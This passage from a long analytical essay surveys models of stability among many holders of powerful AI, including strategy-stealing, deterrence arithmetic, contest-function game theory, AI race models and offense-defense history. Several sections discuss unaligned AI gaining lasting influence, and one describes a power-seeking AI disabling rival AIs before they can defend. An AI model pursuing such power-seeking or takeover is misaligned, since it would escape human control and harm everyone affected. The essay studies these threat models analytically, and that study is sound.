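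Like a pivotal act, this relies on powerful AI to make the world safe, but it does not require any single project to attack the others. Carlsmith imagines the improvement coming from many small actions by different people and systems. Most of his examples concern AI that disobeys its owners, but better software security and faster vaccines would work equally well against an obedient AI with a malicious owner.

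There may be only a short period in which AI can do this work but cannot yet overpower humanity. Carlsmith calls this period a "sweet spot" and would concentrate any slowdown there, because a pause is more useful when AI can strengthen defence during it. He is unsure whether the period will exist or last long. Companies in a race would also be tempted to use their AI to build the next model instead. He therefore still thinks restraint is extremely important, and later wrote an essay about it, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*.

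### Whether defenders can copy an attacker's strategy

Herd fears that one ruthless owner will build up hidden strength and overtake everyone else. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a general reason to think the majority could keep up. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain lasting influence, a group of humans with similar resources could gain about as much with an equivalent strategy.

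Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. We can think of the humans as 99 groups, each with as much as the AI. If building robot factories is the best way to gain power, every group can build them too. There is no reason for any group to do worse than the AI, so humans should end up with about 99% of the influence. The argument also applies if a vicious person with an obedient AI holds the 1%.

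Christiano offered this as an assumption to use in other arguments, and named many ways in which it could fail:

- Aligning AI may be so hard that humans cannot get full use out of their own systems.
- Values may drift over time, so that people's successors no longer want what they wanted.
- Humans are fragile. They need food, air and a habitable planet, which an opponent can threaten to destroy.
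- An opponent may be better at persuading humans than humans are at persuading it.
- An opponent that minds disaster less can take greater risks and drive harder bargains.
- Some people may choose not to compete. In the comments, Christiano added that others may hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

If AI reliably obeys its owners, the first failure largely disappears. Human fragility and recklessness then matter most when an attack takes few resources. If someone releases a deadly pathogen, the other 99 groups could release one too, but this would protect nobody. Symmetry can explain how people might divide influence over the future, but only if there is still a future to influence. Its conclusions, like those of the adverse-selection argument, therefore differ for takeover and destruction. Owners with 99% of the resources have a good chance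 of stopping a rival from growing powerful enough to rule them, but may have no effective defence against one who only wants to kill.

Copying may also fail against someone who wants to rule. Decent owners would have the legal handicap that Otto and SammyDMartin describe. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who commented on Christiano's post, thought people might not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it, especially if their AI defers to their mistakes. A large majority could probably win despite some such handicaps, but if one successful strike ends the contest, the majority will have no time to use its greater resources.

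### The attacker's dilemma

Some attacks would succeed if anyone tried them, so the case for spreading AI also depends on deterrence. After failing to kill Margaret Thatcher in 1984, the IRA declared that it had to be lucky only once, while she would have to be lucky always. People who think attackers have the advantage often quote this statement. In *Multipolar Civilisation Depends on Maintaining an Attacker's Dilemma*, Naci Cankaya (2026) argues that societies can put the attacker at a disadvantage instead. A calculating attacker will hold back if detection is likely, punishment is severe and the gains are small, and societies can create these conditions without a single ruler.

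Detection can favour the defender because a long operation gives defenders many chances to notice it. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, and defenders have an independent 10% chance of spotting each one. The chance that they spot at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Large plots also need many people, any of whom may reveal the plot. AI could weaken this second protection, because an obedient AI can replace the accomplices and will not inform on its owner.

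Cankaya borrows a model from cryptography. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2010), Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell study how parties that distrust one another can compute something together without revealing their private data. Older methods assumed either that everyone follows the rules or that a cheat will do anything. Aumann and Lindell consider a "covert adversary", who is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught.

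They measure protection by a deterrence factor, ε, between 0 and 1. If a strategy would cheat successfully with probability *p*, the honest parties must detect it with probability at least ε × *p*. The 2007 version of the paper explains why the requirement must depend on *p*. Someone who cheats in only 1% of cases is honest in the other 99%, so nobody could detect cheating in half of all cases.

Random checks can make ε high with modest extra work. In a simplified version of the method, one party prepares ten sealed copies of a calculation and the other opens nine at random. If one copy is falsified, it goes undetected only if it is the one left closed, so ε, the chance of catching it, is 9/10.

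Let *G* be the attacker's gain and *L* the penalty if the attack is detected. An attacker who keeps the gain even after detection expects *G* − ε*L*, and should hold back when ε is greater than *G* ÷ *L*. If detection also cancels the gain, the attacker expects (1 − ε)*G* − ε*L*, and should hold back when ε is greater than *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*). The second condition has the same form as the one for deterrence by sabotage. The values below are invented.

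| Gain | Penalty | Detection needed if the attacker keeps the gain | Detection needed if the attacker loses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 33% | 25% |
| 100 | 3,000 | 3% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 300 | No chance is high enough | 77% |

The second row shows the value of a heavy penalty. *Calling Out Cheaters* extends the method so that an honest party who detects cheating also gets an unforgeable certificate that convinces outsiders. The paper predicts that fear of public disgrace or prosecution will make even a small chance of detection enough to deter cheating. If someone could gather similar evidence of attacks with AI, other countries could join in the punishment.

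The third row is the dangerous case because detection does not deter an attacker who can keep a prize larger than any penalty. Defences that only identify the attacker afterwards are then much less useful than ones that interrupt the attack. The calculation also fails for fanatics who do not care about punishment and for leaders who misjudge their chances. Cankaya accepts that a few such people are often unavoidable, and relies on there being enough cooperators to contain them.

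### Herd's reply about hidden assets

Herd answered that this reasoning fails once someone has a superintelligence. Deterrence requires that the victims survive the attack, can punish the attacker, and can monitor everywhere an attacker might prepare. A superintelligence with hidden factories, as in his original scenario, could escape both monitoring and punishment. Its owner would need few human helpers, and a more vicious owner would care less about retaliation that could not reach their hidden assets.

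In the model's terms, Herd expects superintelligence to lower the chance of detection, reduce the penalty and raise the gain all at once. That would move a would-be attacker from the first row of the table to a position worse than the third.

However, a rocket launch, a large excavation or a missing shipment of chips could reveal a plan to build hidden factories while others can still stop it, and they would have AI to help them look for these signs. Secrecy becomes easier once the first factories are running, so monitoring would have to succeed early. Neither side has shown how likely that is.

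Herd also concedes that the attacker's dilemma might keep the peace while nobody has superintelligence, though he does not expect that period to last long. He thinks the dilemma might continue to keep the peace if the owners of AGI agreed to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. This arrangement would combine many holders of AGI with an enforced limit on what they may build.

### Whether the cost of defence keeps growing

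Critics also argue that defence will become unaffordable because every new threat needs another defence, while an attacker can concentrate its resources on one method. An attacker might release two diseases at once against a country that is ready for one pandemic. An attacker facing missile interceptors can build more or faster missiles, or ship a bomb into port in a container.

Defence spending does not always have to grow exponentially while attack spending grows linearly, although some critics conclude that it does. If each threat needs its own defence at 10 billion dollars, defending against 20 threats costs 200 billion and defending against 40 costs 400 billion, which is linear growth. Costs would grow exponentially if every combination of threats needed a separate defence, since 20 threats can combine in about a million ways. But a country that can stop two attacks separately usually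 has most of what it needs to stop them together, apart from extra staff and supplies.

General defences can keep the cost of defence from growing as fast as the number of threats. An air filter works against many airborne germs, including ones nobody has invented yet, and stays in place for later attacks. A vaccine usually works against only one disease, so a new germ usually requires a new vaccine. This is a reason to prefer the general measures on Buterin's and Toner's lists.

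A milder version of the objection still holds. If an attacker can invent a new method for $1 million and each one forces defenders to spend $10 billion, the defenders will eventually run out of money, even though their costs grow only linearly. They can keep up only if new threats appear slowly, if general defences cover most of them, or if AI makes defence cheaper and society much richer. Comparing costs in this way also assumes that a defence exists for every threat.

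### A cheap attack with no affordable defence

Critics cite "mirror life" as a possible threat with no defence. The molecules of these organisms would be mirror images of natural ones, so immune systems might not recognise them. If one person could make such an organism at home and it could destroy the biosphere, filters and vaccines for humans would not save the plants and animals that humans depend on. Deterrence would not stop someone who wanted to destroy the biosphere. The single domain theorem implies that good defences in every other domain would not help.

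None of the main supporters of wide access has a defence for this case, and most of them would turn to some form of restriction. Buterin would use his pause on computing power if he saw signs of imminent catastrophe. Carlsmith would slow AI development while people used existing safe systems to look for countermeasures. Narayanan and Kapoor would control the materials and equipment, and warn that governments that neglect resilience may have to take harsher measures later. Toner would accept only a limited delay to release, and says of a world with several such threats at once, "I don't particularly like our chances". Wei Dai thought that if strategy-stealing failed, the alternatives were to seek an advantage large enough to take over the world or to get governments to coordinate, which are essentially the two other remedies.

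Supporters of wide access can still object to imposing those remedies now, before anyone has shown that such an attack exists. Waiting is reasonable if the warning will come early enough to act on. But Buterin's pause works only if manufacturers have already put the controls into their chips, so governments would have to prepare for restriction before knowing whether they will need it. Buterin also expects that a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier, and a two-year pause would delay that by two years at most. If researchers had found no defence by then, and the attack needed no rare materials, his plan would include no further remedy.

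## What game theory says about stability without an authority

Herd, Tyre and their critics argue mostly from imagined scenarios, but economists have built mathematical models of much the same situation. They call it anarchy because no higher authority enforces agreements or protects property. In the best-known model, anarchy becomes more unequal when attacking takes few resources, but this alone does not destroy it. Anarchy can also collapse when defending takes few resources.

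### How a lead in fighting becomes a lead in resources

The models start from a formula for who wins a fight, known as a contest success function. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, takes the usual version from the economist Gordon Tullock:

*p*₁ = *F*₁^*m* ÷ (*F*₁^*m* + *F*₂^*m*)

*F*₁ and *F*₂ are the fighting efforts of the two sides, and *p*₁ is the first side's chance of winning the whole prize, or its share if the sides divide the prize. The decisiveness parameter, *m*, sets how strongly a lead in effort turns into a larger share. If one side puts in 150 and the other 100, the stronger side gets 55% when *m* is 0.5, 60% when it is 1, 69% when it is 2 and 98% when it is 10.

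Luck lowers *m*, because the more chance affects a battle, the less an extra gun improves the odds (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006, *Economics of Conflict*). Garfinkel and Skaperdas also wrote that they knew of no attempt to estimate such formulas from real conflicts. We have no measured value of *m* for tank warfare, let alone for a war between AIs.

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) uses the formula to ask when anarchy lasts. Each contestant divides its effort between using the resources it holds and fighting to keep them or take more. Hirshleifer finds that anarchy is sustainable only if the returns to fighting diminish strongly, which means that *m* must be low enough, and incomes stay above the minimum that contestants need to survive.

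A simplified case shows why *m* matters. Suppose two sides spend the same share of their resources on fighting, divide everything according to the formula, and begin again with what they won. A side with *r* times its rival's resources also makes *r* times the fighting effort, so it wins *r*^*m* times as much. If one side starts with 1.5 times as much as the other, the ratio changes as follows:

| Round | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 1 | *m* = 2 |
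|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.22 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 1.5 | 5.06 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 1.5 | 25.6 |

When *m* is below 1, the weaker side catches up. When it is above 1, the leader soon has almost everything.

Even when *m* is below 1, the two sides can end up very unequal. If one side always spends 30% of its resources on fighting and the other 20%, the ratio of their resources settles at 1.5 when *m* is 0.5, at about 5 when *m* is 0.8 and at about 38 when *m* is 0.9. At 38 to 1, the weaker side has less than 3% of the resources, which may be too little to live on. The survival condition can therefore fail even though the fighting would have settled down. It can also fail as new holders arrive, because each holder's share shrinks.

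Hirshleifer describes two ways for anarchy to end. It can give way to hierarchy, in which some contestants come to rule others, or to "amorphy", in which nobody defends resources. A later version, *Anarchy and its breakdown* (2009), gives the open sea as an example of amorphy, because food there moves about so much that fish do not hold territories.

A hierarchy may have several rulers, and they may not be benevolent. *What Kind of Order Out of Anarchy?* models a world in which lords or mafia bosses sell protection. Several lords usually end up competing, and they waste everything that people save by sharing the cost of defence. The population can be worse off than it was without a state.

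Hirshleifer's result supports part of the instability argument, that a world with many holders of AI will not last if a small lead turns into a much larger one. But the contestants in the model fight over resources and never destroy them, so it can describe a takeover but not a pathogen that kills billions.

### Why decisiveness is different from an offence advantage

In Tullock's formula, two sides that make the same effort always have equal chances, whatever the value of *m*. To represent an offence advantage, Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a version with another parameter, φ, which is the attacker's chance of winning when both sides make the same effort:

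*p*(attacker) = φ*F*ₐ^*m* ÷ (φ*F*ₐ^*m* + (1 − φ)*F*ᵈ^*m*)

*F*ₐ is the attacker's effort and *F*ᵈ the defender's. The table gives the attacker's chance of winning for some invented values.

| | Attacker makes half the effort | Equal effort | Attacker makes twice the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offence favoured (φ = 0.7), *m* = 0.5 | 62% | 70% | 77% |
| Offence favoured (φ = 0.7), *m* = 3 | 23% | 70% | 95% |
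| Defence favoured (φ = 0.3), *m* = 0.5 | 23% | 30% | 38% |
| Defence favoured (φ = 0.3), *m* = 3 | 5% | 30% | 77% |

In the top row, an attacker with half the defender's strength still usually wins, which should worry people who fear malcontents. The world in the bottom row is safe from malcontents, but a large power can conquer its neighbours even though defence has the advantage. Tyre similarly distinguishes fighting that favours the attacker from fighting that favours the more intelligent side.

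The two parameters also have different effects over time. Suppose one side always attacks, the other always defends, and both reinvest their winnings as before. With φ at 0.7, each round raises the ratio to the power *m* and then multiplies it by 2.33 (0.7 ÷ 0.3). If *m* is 0.5, the ratio rises to about 5.4 and stays there, so the attacker gains a great deal but does not take over. If *m* is 2, whichever side pulls far enough ahead will take nearly everything, and the offence advantage mainly makes this easier for the attacker.

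### What it costs to stay armed

Anarchy can be stable and still leave people badly off. In *Anarchy*, Skaperdas (2005) models two countries that must choose between guns and butter, and finds that a higher *m* always leads both to buy more guns, which leaves less to consume. Wittenberg's *To Prey or Not to Prey?* finds the least predation either when seizing things works badly or when one player is too weak to matter. The second case is close to having a dominant authority.

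Skaperdas also gives a reason to doubt that productive people will outfight ruthless ones. A country that is bad at making butter gives up less of it for each gun, so it buys more guns. In his basic model, if *m* is 1, a country half as productive as its neighbour buys about 1.4 times as many guns and has a 59% chance of winning. Skaperdas compares this with the nomads of Central Asia, who repeatedly conquered richer states. Christiano's argument that holders of 99% of the resources should get 99% of the influence assumes they would fight as hard as the attacker. But Skaperdas warns against taking his own result literally, because it weakens or disappears under other assumptions about production.

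Tullock's formula also makes complete disarmament impossible. If neither side has any weapons, each gets half, but a side that then buys a single gun gets everything. Hirshleifer's 1989 paper shows that this changes if success depends on the difference between the two efforts instead of their ratio, because a side that spends nothing then still keeps something. With a prize worth 100 and a suitable value for decisiveness, the first dollar that either side spends on weapons wins it no more than a dollar, so neither gains by arming.

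Hirshleifer thinks the difference version fits wars in which the loser has refuges, information is poor and the winner gets tired. In this model, hiding places help to keep the peace, because nobody can take everything from a rival who has one. Herd, by contrast, expects hidden bases to help a ruthless AI. Herd's fear is that a hidden side will grow stronger in secret, and the model does not include such growth.

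### When a single attack pays

Contest models describe long struggles over resources, but a government with one chance to attack has a simpler decision. Suppose it values peace at 10, sole control of the world at 20 and a failed attack at 0. An attack with a chance *p* of succeeding is then worth 20*p*, which is more than 10 only if *p* is above 50%. An offence advantage that raises the chance of success from 20% to 40% would therefore not cause a war between such governments.

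Second-strike capability makes a failed attack much worse for the attacker. If an attack that leaves the victim able to retaliate is worth −100, attacking is worthwhile only when 20*p* − 100(1 − *p*) is more than 10, so *p* must be above about 92%. To succeed, the attacker must destroy almost every weapon the victim could use to retaliate, which may be much harder than defeating its army. As Katzke and Futerman observe, the United States might win an all-out war with China but would not risk losing one major city to do so.

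Fear works in the opposite direction. Suppose a government thinks there is a chance *w* that its rival will strike first, and that suffering the first blow would be worth 0. Waiting is now worth only 10(1 − *w*), and the chance of success that justifies an attack falls:

| | No fear of attack | 40% fear of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attack worth 0 | 50% | 30% |
| Failed attack brings retaliation worth −100 | 92% | 88% |

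Without retaliation, two governments can end up in a war that neither wants because each fears the other will strike first. If both think an attack has a 35% chance of success, neither attacks while it feels safe, but both do better by attacking once each believes the other is more than 30% likely to strike first. This fear has little effect when there is retaliation.

AI could undermine this protection without making ordinary attacks easier. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a missile defence good enough to stop nuclear retaliation. Such a system would move its owner from the bottom row of the table to the top one, even though it sounds defensive.

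All these figures depend on what a government wants. One that values peace at 18 needs a 90% chance of success before it attacks, even if it does not fear retaliation. The philosophy paper *War or peace?* (2006) criticises earlier analyses of anarchy for assuming that everyone has the same preferences. Following Hobbes, it distinguishes moderates, who most want mutual cooperation, from dominators, who do not. In its analysis, the outcome depends on how they interact over time. Herd's argument relies on the same difference between people.

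### Repeated conflict and permanent victory

Repetition can make peace worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma like Herd's. With the scores used earlier, an owner who attacks a peaceful rival scores 4 instead of 3, a gain of 1. If the victim never trusts the attacker again, both score 1 instead of 3 in every later round, so the attacker loses 2 each time. Staying peaceful is therefore better whenever the chance of another round is more than one in three.

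This works only if the victim survives to the next round. If an attack has a chance *x* of eliminating the victim, after which the attacker scores 4 in every round, and each round is 90% likely to be followed by another, attacking gives the higher expected score when *x* is above 63%. Greater patience raises this threshold, but never above two-thirds. When an attack is likely enough to eliminate the victim, the repeated game becomes a single decision again. The commenter who told Herd that real conflicts rarely end after one move was therefore right only about attacks that leave survivors able to respond.

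Caring about the future can even cause a war. Rivals normally have good reasons to settle, since war is destructive and its outcome is uncertain. But Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that a victory can improve the winner's position for many years, which a series of short settlements cannot do. For example, suppose two equal rivals produce 100 a year between them and each spends 10 on arms. If they settle, each keeps 40. If they fight, half of that year's remaining output is lost, and the winner takes the rest and then gets the full 100 every later year without needing any arms. War therefore lowers each side's expected income from 40 to 20 in the first year but raises it from 40 to 50 in every later year. A ruler who looks ten years ahead would fight, even though one who looks only one year ahead would settle.

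The example assumes that nobody retaliates and that no new rival ever appears. Superintelligence might make both assumptions true for whoever wins, which is why Herd and Aschenbrenner consider it so important.

### The commitment problem

Rivals could avoid such a war if each could credibly promise to leave the other enough in future. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which Rendall and colleagues cite, explains how a commitment problem may prevent this. A state that is growing stronger can promise its rival a fair share, but nothing will force it to keep that promise once it is strong.

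Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. This year the declining state would have a 50% chance of winning, so war is worth 40 to it (50 − 10). Next year its chance will be 10%, and war will be worth nothing to it (10 − 10). The rising state could then take the whole territory without a fight. It would be willing to promise now to leave its rival 45, which would make both better off than if they fought. But it would have no reason to keep that promise next year, so the declining state attacks this year.

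A commitment problem requires only a large and foreseeable change in power, not an offence advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States decided against it, so a commitment problem creates a motive for war without making war certain.

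*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage against them. If those countries were sure that it would gain such an advantage and wanted to use it against them, the paper argues, a credible promise would be hard to make and might need technical breakthroughs. The paper considers it more realistic that they would be unsure. Partial reassurance might then be enough, because a government that only suspects the worst has less reason to start a war. This conclusion is more hopeful than Fearon's logic suggests, but it depends on rivals continuing to doubt that the American project will succeed.

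### Why more investment can favour attackers first and defenders later

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that the ratio of costs may change as forces grow, although Jervis's arms-race arithmetic assumed it stays the same. In the paper's models of invasions and cyberattacks, as both sides spend more, the increase first helps the attacker and then the defender.

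Suppose a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender each have an independent probability *q* of finding any one of them. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use a flaw only if the attacker alone finds it, which has a probability of *q*(1 − *q*). The attacker's chance of having at least one usable flaw is then 1 − (1 − *q*(1 − *q*))¹⁰.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker has a usable flaw |
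|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

At first, better tools help the attacker because the two sides rarely find the same flaws. Later, the defender has found nearly all of them, and trying harder hardly helps the attacker because there is little left to exploit. If there are ten flaws and the defender finds each with a probability of 99%, an attacker who finds all ten has only about a 10% chance of having one that still works.

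The same happens on a long border. When both armies are small, the attacker can concentrate its troops at a point the defender has left almost empty. When both are large, the defender can fill the whole line, and the attacker runs out of room to concentrate more troops in one place. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that if France and Germany had both had twice the resources in 1940, France might have extended its Maginot Line to cover the Belgian border.

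Four conditions are together enough to produce this pattern:

- A fully defended point is safe.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully defend every point.
- With less investment, the attacker can find a gap.
- The attack as a whole succeeds only if it succeeds somewhere.

The first two of the four conditions matter most for the instability argument. Bostrom's hypothetical easy nuclear weapons fail the first, because no amount of spending makes a city safe from one. Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile attacks are unlikely to meet all four conditions, while drone-swarm attacks may. They leave pathogens to later work. Software fails the second condition if programmers add new flaws faster than anyone finds the old ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple model assumes that no new flaws appear and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both sides used similar AI tools, they would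 tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender.

If AI follows this pattern, restrictions could do harm by holding both sides in the middle of the table, where attackers do best. But reaching the bottom row means passing through the middle, so supporters of wide access need a way to survive that period, for example by giving defenders the better tools first.

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models AI in computer security and finds a related pattern in the attacker's effort. As the defender invests more, the attacker at first uses more AI because there is more defence to wear down, and then less because attacking is no longer worthwhile. Under the paper's conditions, the race settles into a stable state that remains costly for both sides.

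### Whether the first AI can strike before others are ready

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, use time instead of money. Their draft paper on the "polarity problem" asks whether the future will contain one superintelligence or several. An AI that seeks power has a reason to disable all possible rivals. Whether it succeeds against the next AI to appear depends on three quantities: how far the second AI lags behind the first, how long the first takes to prepare an attack, and how long the second takes to prepare a defence. One power results if:

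attack time < lag + defence time

If the second AI starts 60 days after the first, an attack takes 6 days and a defence takes 3, the second AI completes its defence 57 days too late. If it starts 15 days after the first and an attack takes 30 days, its defence is ready on day 18 and both AIs survive. The second AI can therefore lose even if defence is much quicker than attack, because it starts late. An offence advantage makes a single dominant power more likely but is not necessary for one to emerge.

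Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer several powers to a single winner. If each AI had a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single winner would be safe only one time in ten, but a large population would probably include some AIs that advocated for humanity. They accept that this could be wrong if a long conflict among the AIs caused human casualties. The comparison is less helpful for obedient AI, because the outcome then depends on whether its owners are benevolent.

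The model assumes that work on defence starts only once the second AI is ready, which makes an outcome with one power more likely. It also assumes that a finished defence is permanent, which makes an outcome with several powers more likely. Buterin and Toner want people to build defences before anyone has superintelligence, in which case much of the time needed to build them would already have passed by then. Having more developers would also tend to shorten the lag between the first and second AI, making several powers more likely.

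### Races and the case for mutual restraint

Other models deal with the period before anyone has such an AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to finish first, each of which can improve its chances by taking fewer precautions. Each team values its own safe victory most and a disaster at nothing, and it values a rival's safe victory less the more the teams dislike each other. More teams and more hostility can both raise the danger. Each team chooses only once, so none can respond to a rival that takes fewer precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's abilities. Emery-Xu and co-authors (2024) later studied how uncertainty about rivals' abilities affects what developers invest in safety.

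Countries seem to have no hope of avoiding a race if only relative strength counts. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Slowing down for safety therefore reduces a country's security, so both countries race and cut safety to the minimum. But this definition of security leaves out the possibility of disaster, so the conclusion follows almost directly from the choice of payoffs. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes cases where the costs of winning a race to superintelligence exceed the benefits, and concludes that self-interest could then lead countries to a moratorium.

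*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes the risk of catastrophe in its model of an AGI race but finds that this risk does not slow the race. In the model, a player who waits does not make a catastrophe any less likely, so its size has no effect on the decision to deploy. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, waiting avoids the war, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

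In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite result because slowing down can reduce the danger in their model. Two firms choose how fast to improve their AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Whenever the more advanced AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm's profits grow with its own progress and shrink with its rival's.

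Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research moves at half the firms' maximum speed. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, each firm's profits grow faster by 0.5. A leader who slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up 1, because the rival's progress hurts it either way. If the disaster rate is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, the results are:

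| Disaster rate | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing is stable, and permanent restraint is not |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Both racing and restraint are stable |
| Above 1 | Restraint is stable, and a permanent race is not |

"Stable" means neither firm gains by changing its plan alone. In the middle range, both firms would be better off if both showed restraint, but neither can bring that about by slowing down if the other will race regardless. One way to sustain restraint is for each firm to keep pace with safety as long as the other does, and to race forever if the other breaks away.

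Secrecy weakens this threat. If firms can see a rival's progress only when it releases a model, a long delay lets a cheat build a large lead before anyone responds, and restraint in the middle range breaks down once the delay is too long. Knowing more about a rival helps in this model but hurts in Armstrong's, because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use the information to respond to a breach, while Armstrong's teams choose only once.

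Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. But the disaster in their model harms both players equally, as a loss of control over AI would. The model does not cover a state that expects to destroy its rival and survive, because that state would have different payoffs. The model also has only two players, so it cannot show whether restraint would last if the number of players grew to a hundred.

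Martin and Kelly's *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (November 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. This holds only if each prefers joint restraint to racing ahead alone, as in the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. Even then, restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained, as Wagman writes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026). Martin and Kelly's second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, addresses this condition by arguing that outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier AI.

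In a model from *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), whether a state gains by breaking an agreement can depend on how quickly others detect it. The model sets the value of keeping the agreement at 1 and the value of a catastrophe at 0. Suppose that winning a race is worth 2, losing it is worth 0, and a race has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. A state then gains by breaking the agreement only if it would have more than a 62.5% chance of winning a race that avoids catastrophe. If others notice at once, its chance is close to 50%, and breaking the agreement is worth about 0.8. If it can build a lead in secret and raise its chance to 90%, breaking the agreement is worth 1.44.

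## What the history of weapons and arms control shows

If easy attack makes a world of many armed rivals unstable, periods when attack was easy should have had more wars than other periods, or ended with fewer states. Political scientists have tested this against several centuries of European war and reached opposite conclusions. The history of nuclear and biological weapons bears on a different claim, that only an authority above all states can control a very dangerous technology.

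### The case that easy conquest brings war

Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argues that war is far more likely when conquest is easy, or when leaders believe it is. He gives ten reasons, several of which Jervis had already described. Others concern diplomacy. When a small loss can lead to a large one, governments keep more secrets, break agreements more readily and present their neighbours with a fait accompli instead of negotiating. Small changes in strength also become alarming. A state that falls from twice its rival's strength to half of it is still safe if an attacker needs three times the defender's forces, but it can be conquered if 1.5 times is enough.

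To test the theory, Van Evera scored the great powers of Europe period by period:

| Period | Weapons and armies favoured | Overall balance favoured | Leaders thought it favoured | War among great powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Defence | Neither | Neither | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Attack | Attack | Attack | High |
| 1816–56 | Defence | Defence | Defence | Low |
| 1856–71 | Neither | Attack | Attack | Medium |
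| 1871–90 | Defence | Defence | Defence | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defence | Defence | Attack | High |
| 1919–45 | Attack | Attack | Attack | High |
| 1945–1990s | Defence | Defence | Defence | Low |

In Van Evera's scores, war follows leaders' beliefs about the balance closely and the actual balance more loosely. But the scores are his own estimates from standard histories, and he calls the data sketchy. His overall balance also includes diplomacy. It favours attack in 1856–71 mainly because Britain and Russia stayed out while France and Prussia fought their neighbours one at a time. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, objects that including diplomacy comes close to saying that war is less likely when states act to avoid it. He also disputes the score for the years after 1815, which rests partly on governments having given up Napoleon's mass armies. Fearon argues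 that once everyone knows how to raise a mass army, a neighbour's small army makes attack more tempting.

Van Evera's other main example, ancient China, had about 200 independent states in the eighth century BCE, seven in the late fifth century and one by 221 BCE. Over that period, mass infantry replaced chariots, rulers introduced conscription, and siege engines improved. Armies grew large enough to surround a border fort with some troops and march past it with the rest. War became almost constant, and the state of Qin completed its conquest of the others in nine years.

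Qin's unification of China is the closest historical match to the claim that easy attack leads to a dominant authority, but the evidence is partly circular, because Van Evera uses the falling number of states to measure how strong attack had become. The Qin dynasty also collapsed only about 15 years after its victory, although later dynasties reunited the country.

### Whether a false belief caused the First World War

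The table's most important row is 1890–1918, where belief and reality differ. Machine guns, barbed wire and trenches had given defenders a large advantage, but Van Evera (1984) argues in *The Cult of the Offensive* that Europe's armies glorified attack, and that civilian leaders and the public assumed it worked better than defence. France adopted a highly offensive war plan in 1913, and Russia did so in 1914. In the crisis of July 1914, both mobilised early for fear of being too late, while Germany and Austria acted partly because they expected their position to get worse.

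If this account is right, governments might also start a war over superintelligence because they wrongly believe that whoever builds it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Their belief would matter more than whether the advantage is real.

Keir Lieber rejects the account in *The New History of World War I and What It Means* (Lieber, 2007). He argues from newly available evidence that German leaders knew the war would almost certainly be long and bloody, and provoked it anyway because they wanted to dominate Europe. In his view, they had no bold plan for a quick victory, and fear that their enemies would move first was not why they attacked. Jack Snyder, another political scientist who had written about the offensive doctrines of 1914, replied in *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (Snyder and Lieber, 2008).

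The dispute matters because scholars drew much of the theory from 1914 and then used 1914 to test it. Fearon adds that, even if the older account is right, a faith in attack that reliably caused war should have caused one sooner. The great powers of Europe did not fight one another between 1871 and 1914, though this faith was supposedly at its height for the last 24 of those years.

### Why decisive wars may be rarer

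Fearon's own test compares two long periods, using the political scientist Jack Levy's data on wars involving great powers.

| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars between great powers | 20 (0.14 a year) | 4 (0.04 a year) |
| Wars involving at least one great power | 32 (0.22 a year) | 18 (0.18 a year) |
| Median length of wars involving a great power | 4 years | Under 10 months |
| Average great-power battle deaths in those wars | 152,070 | 38,620 |

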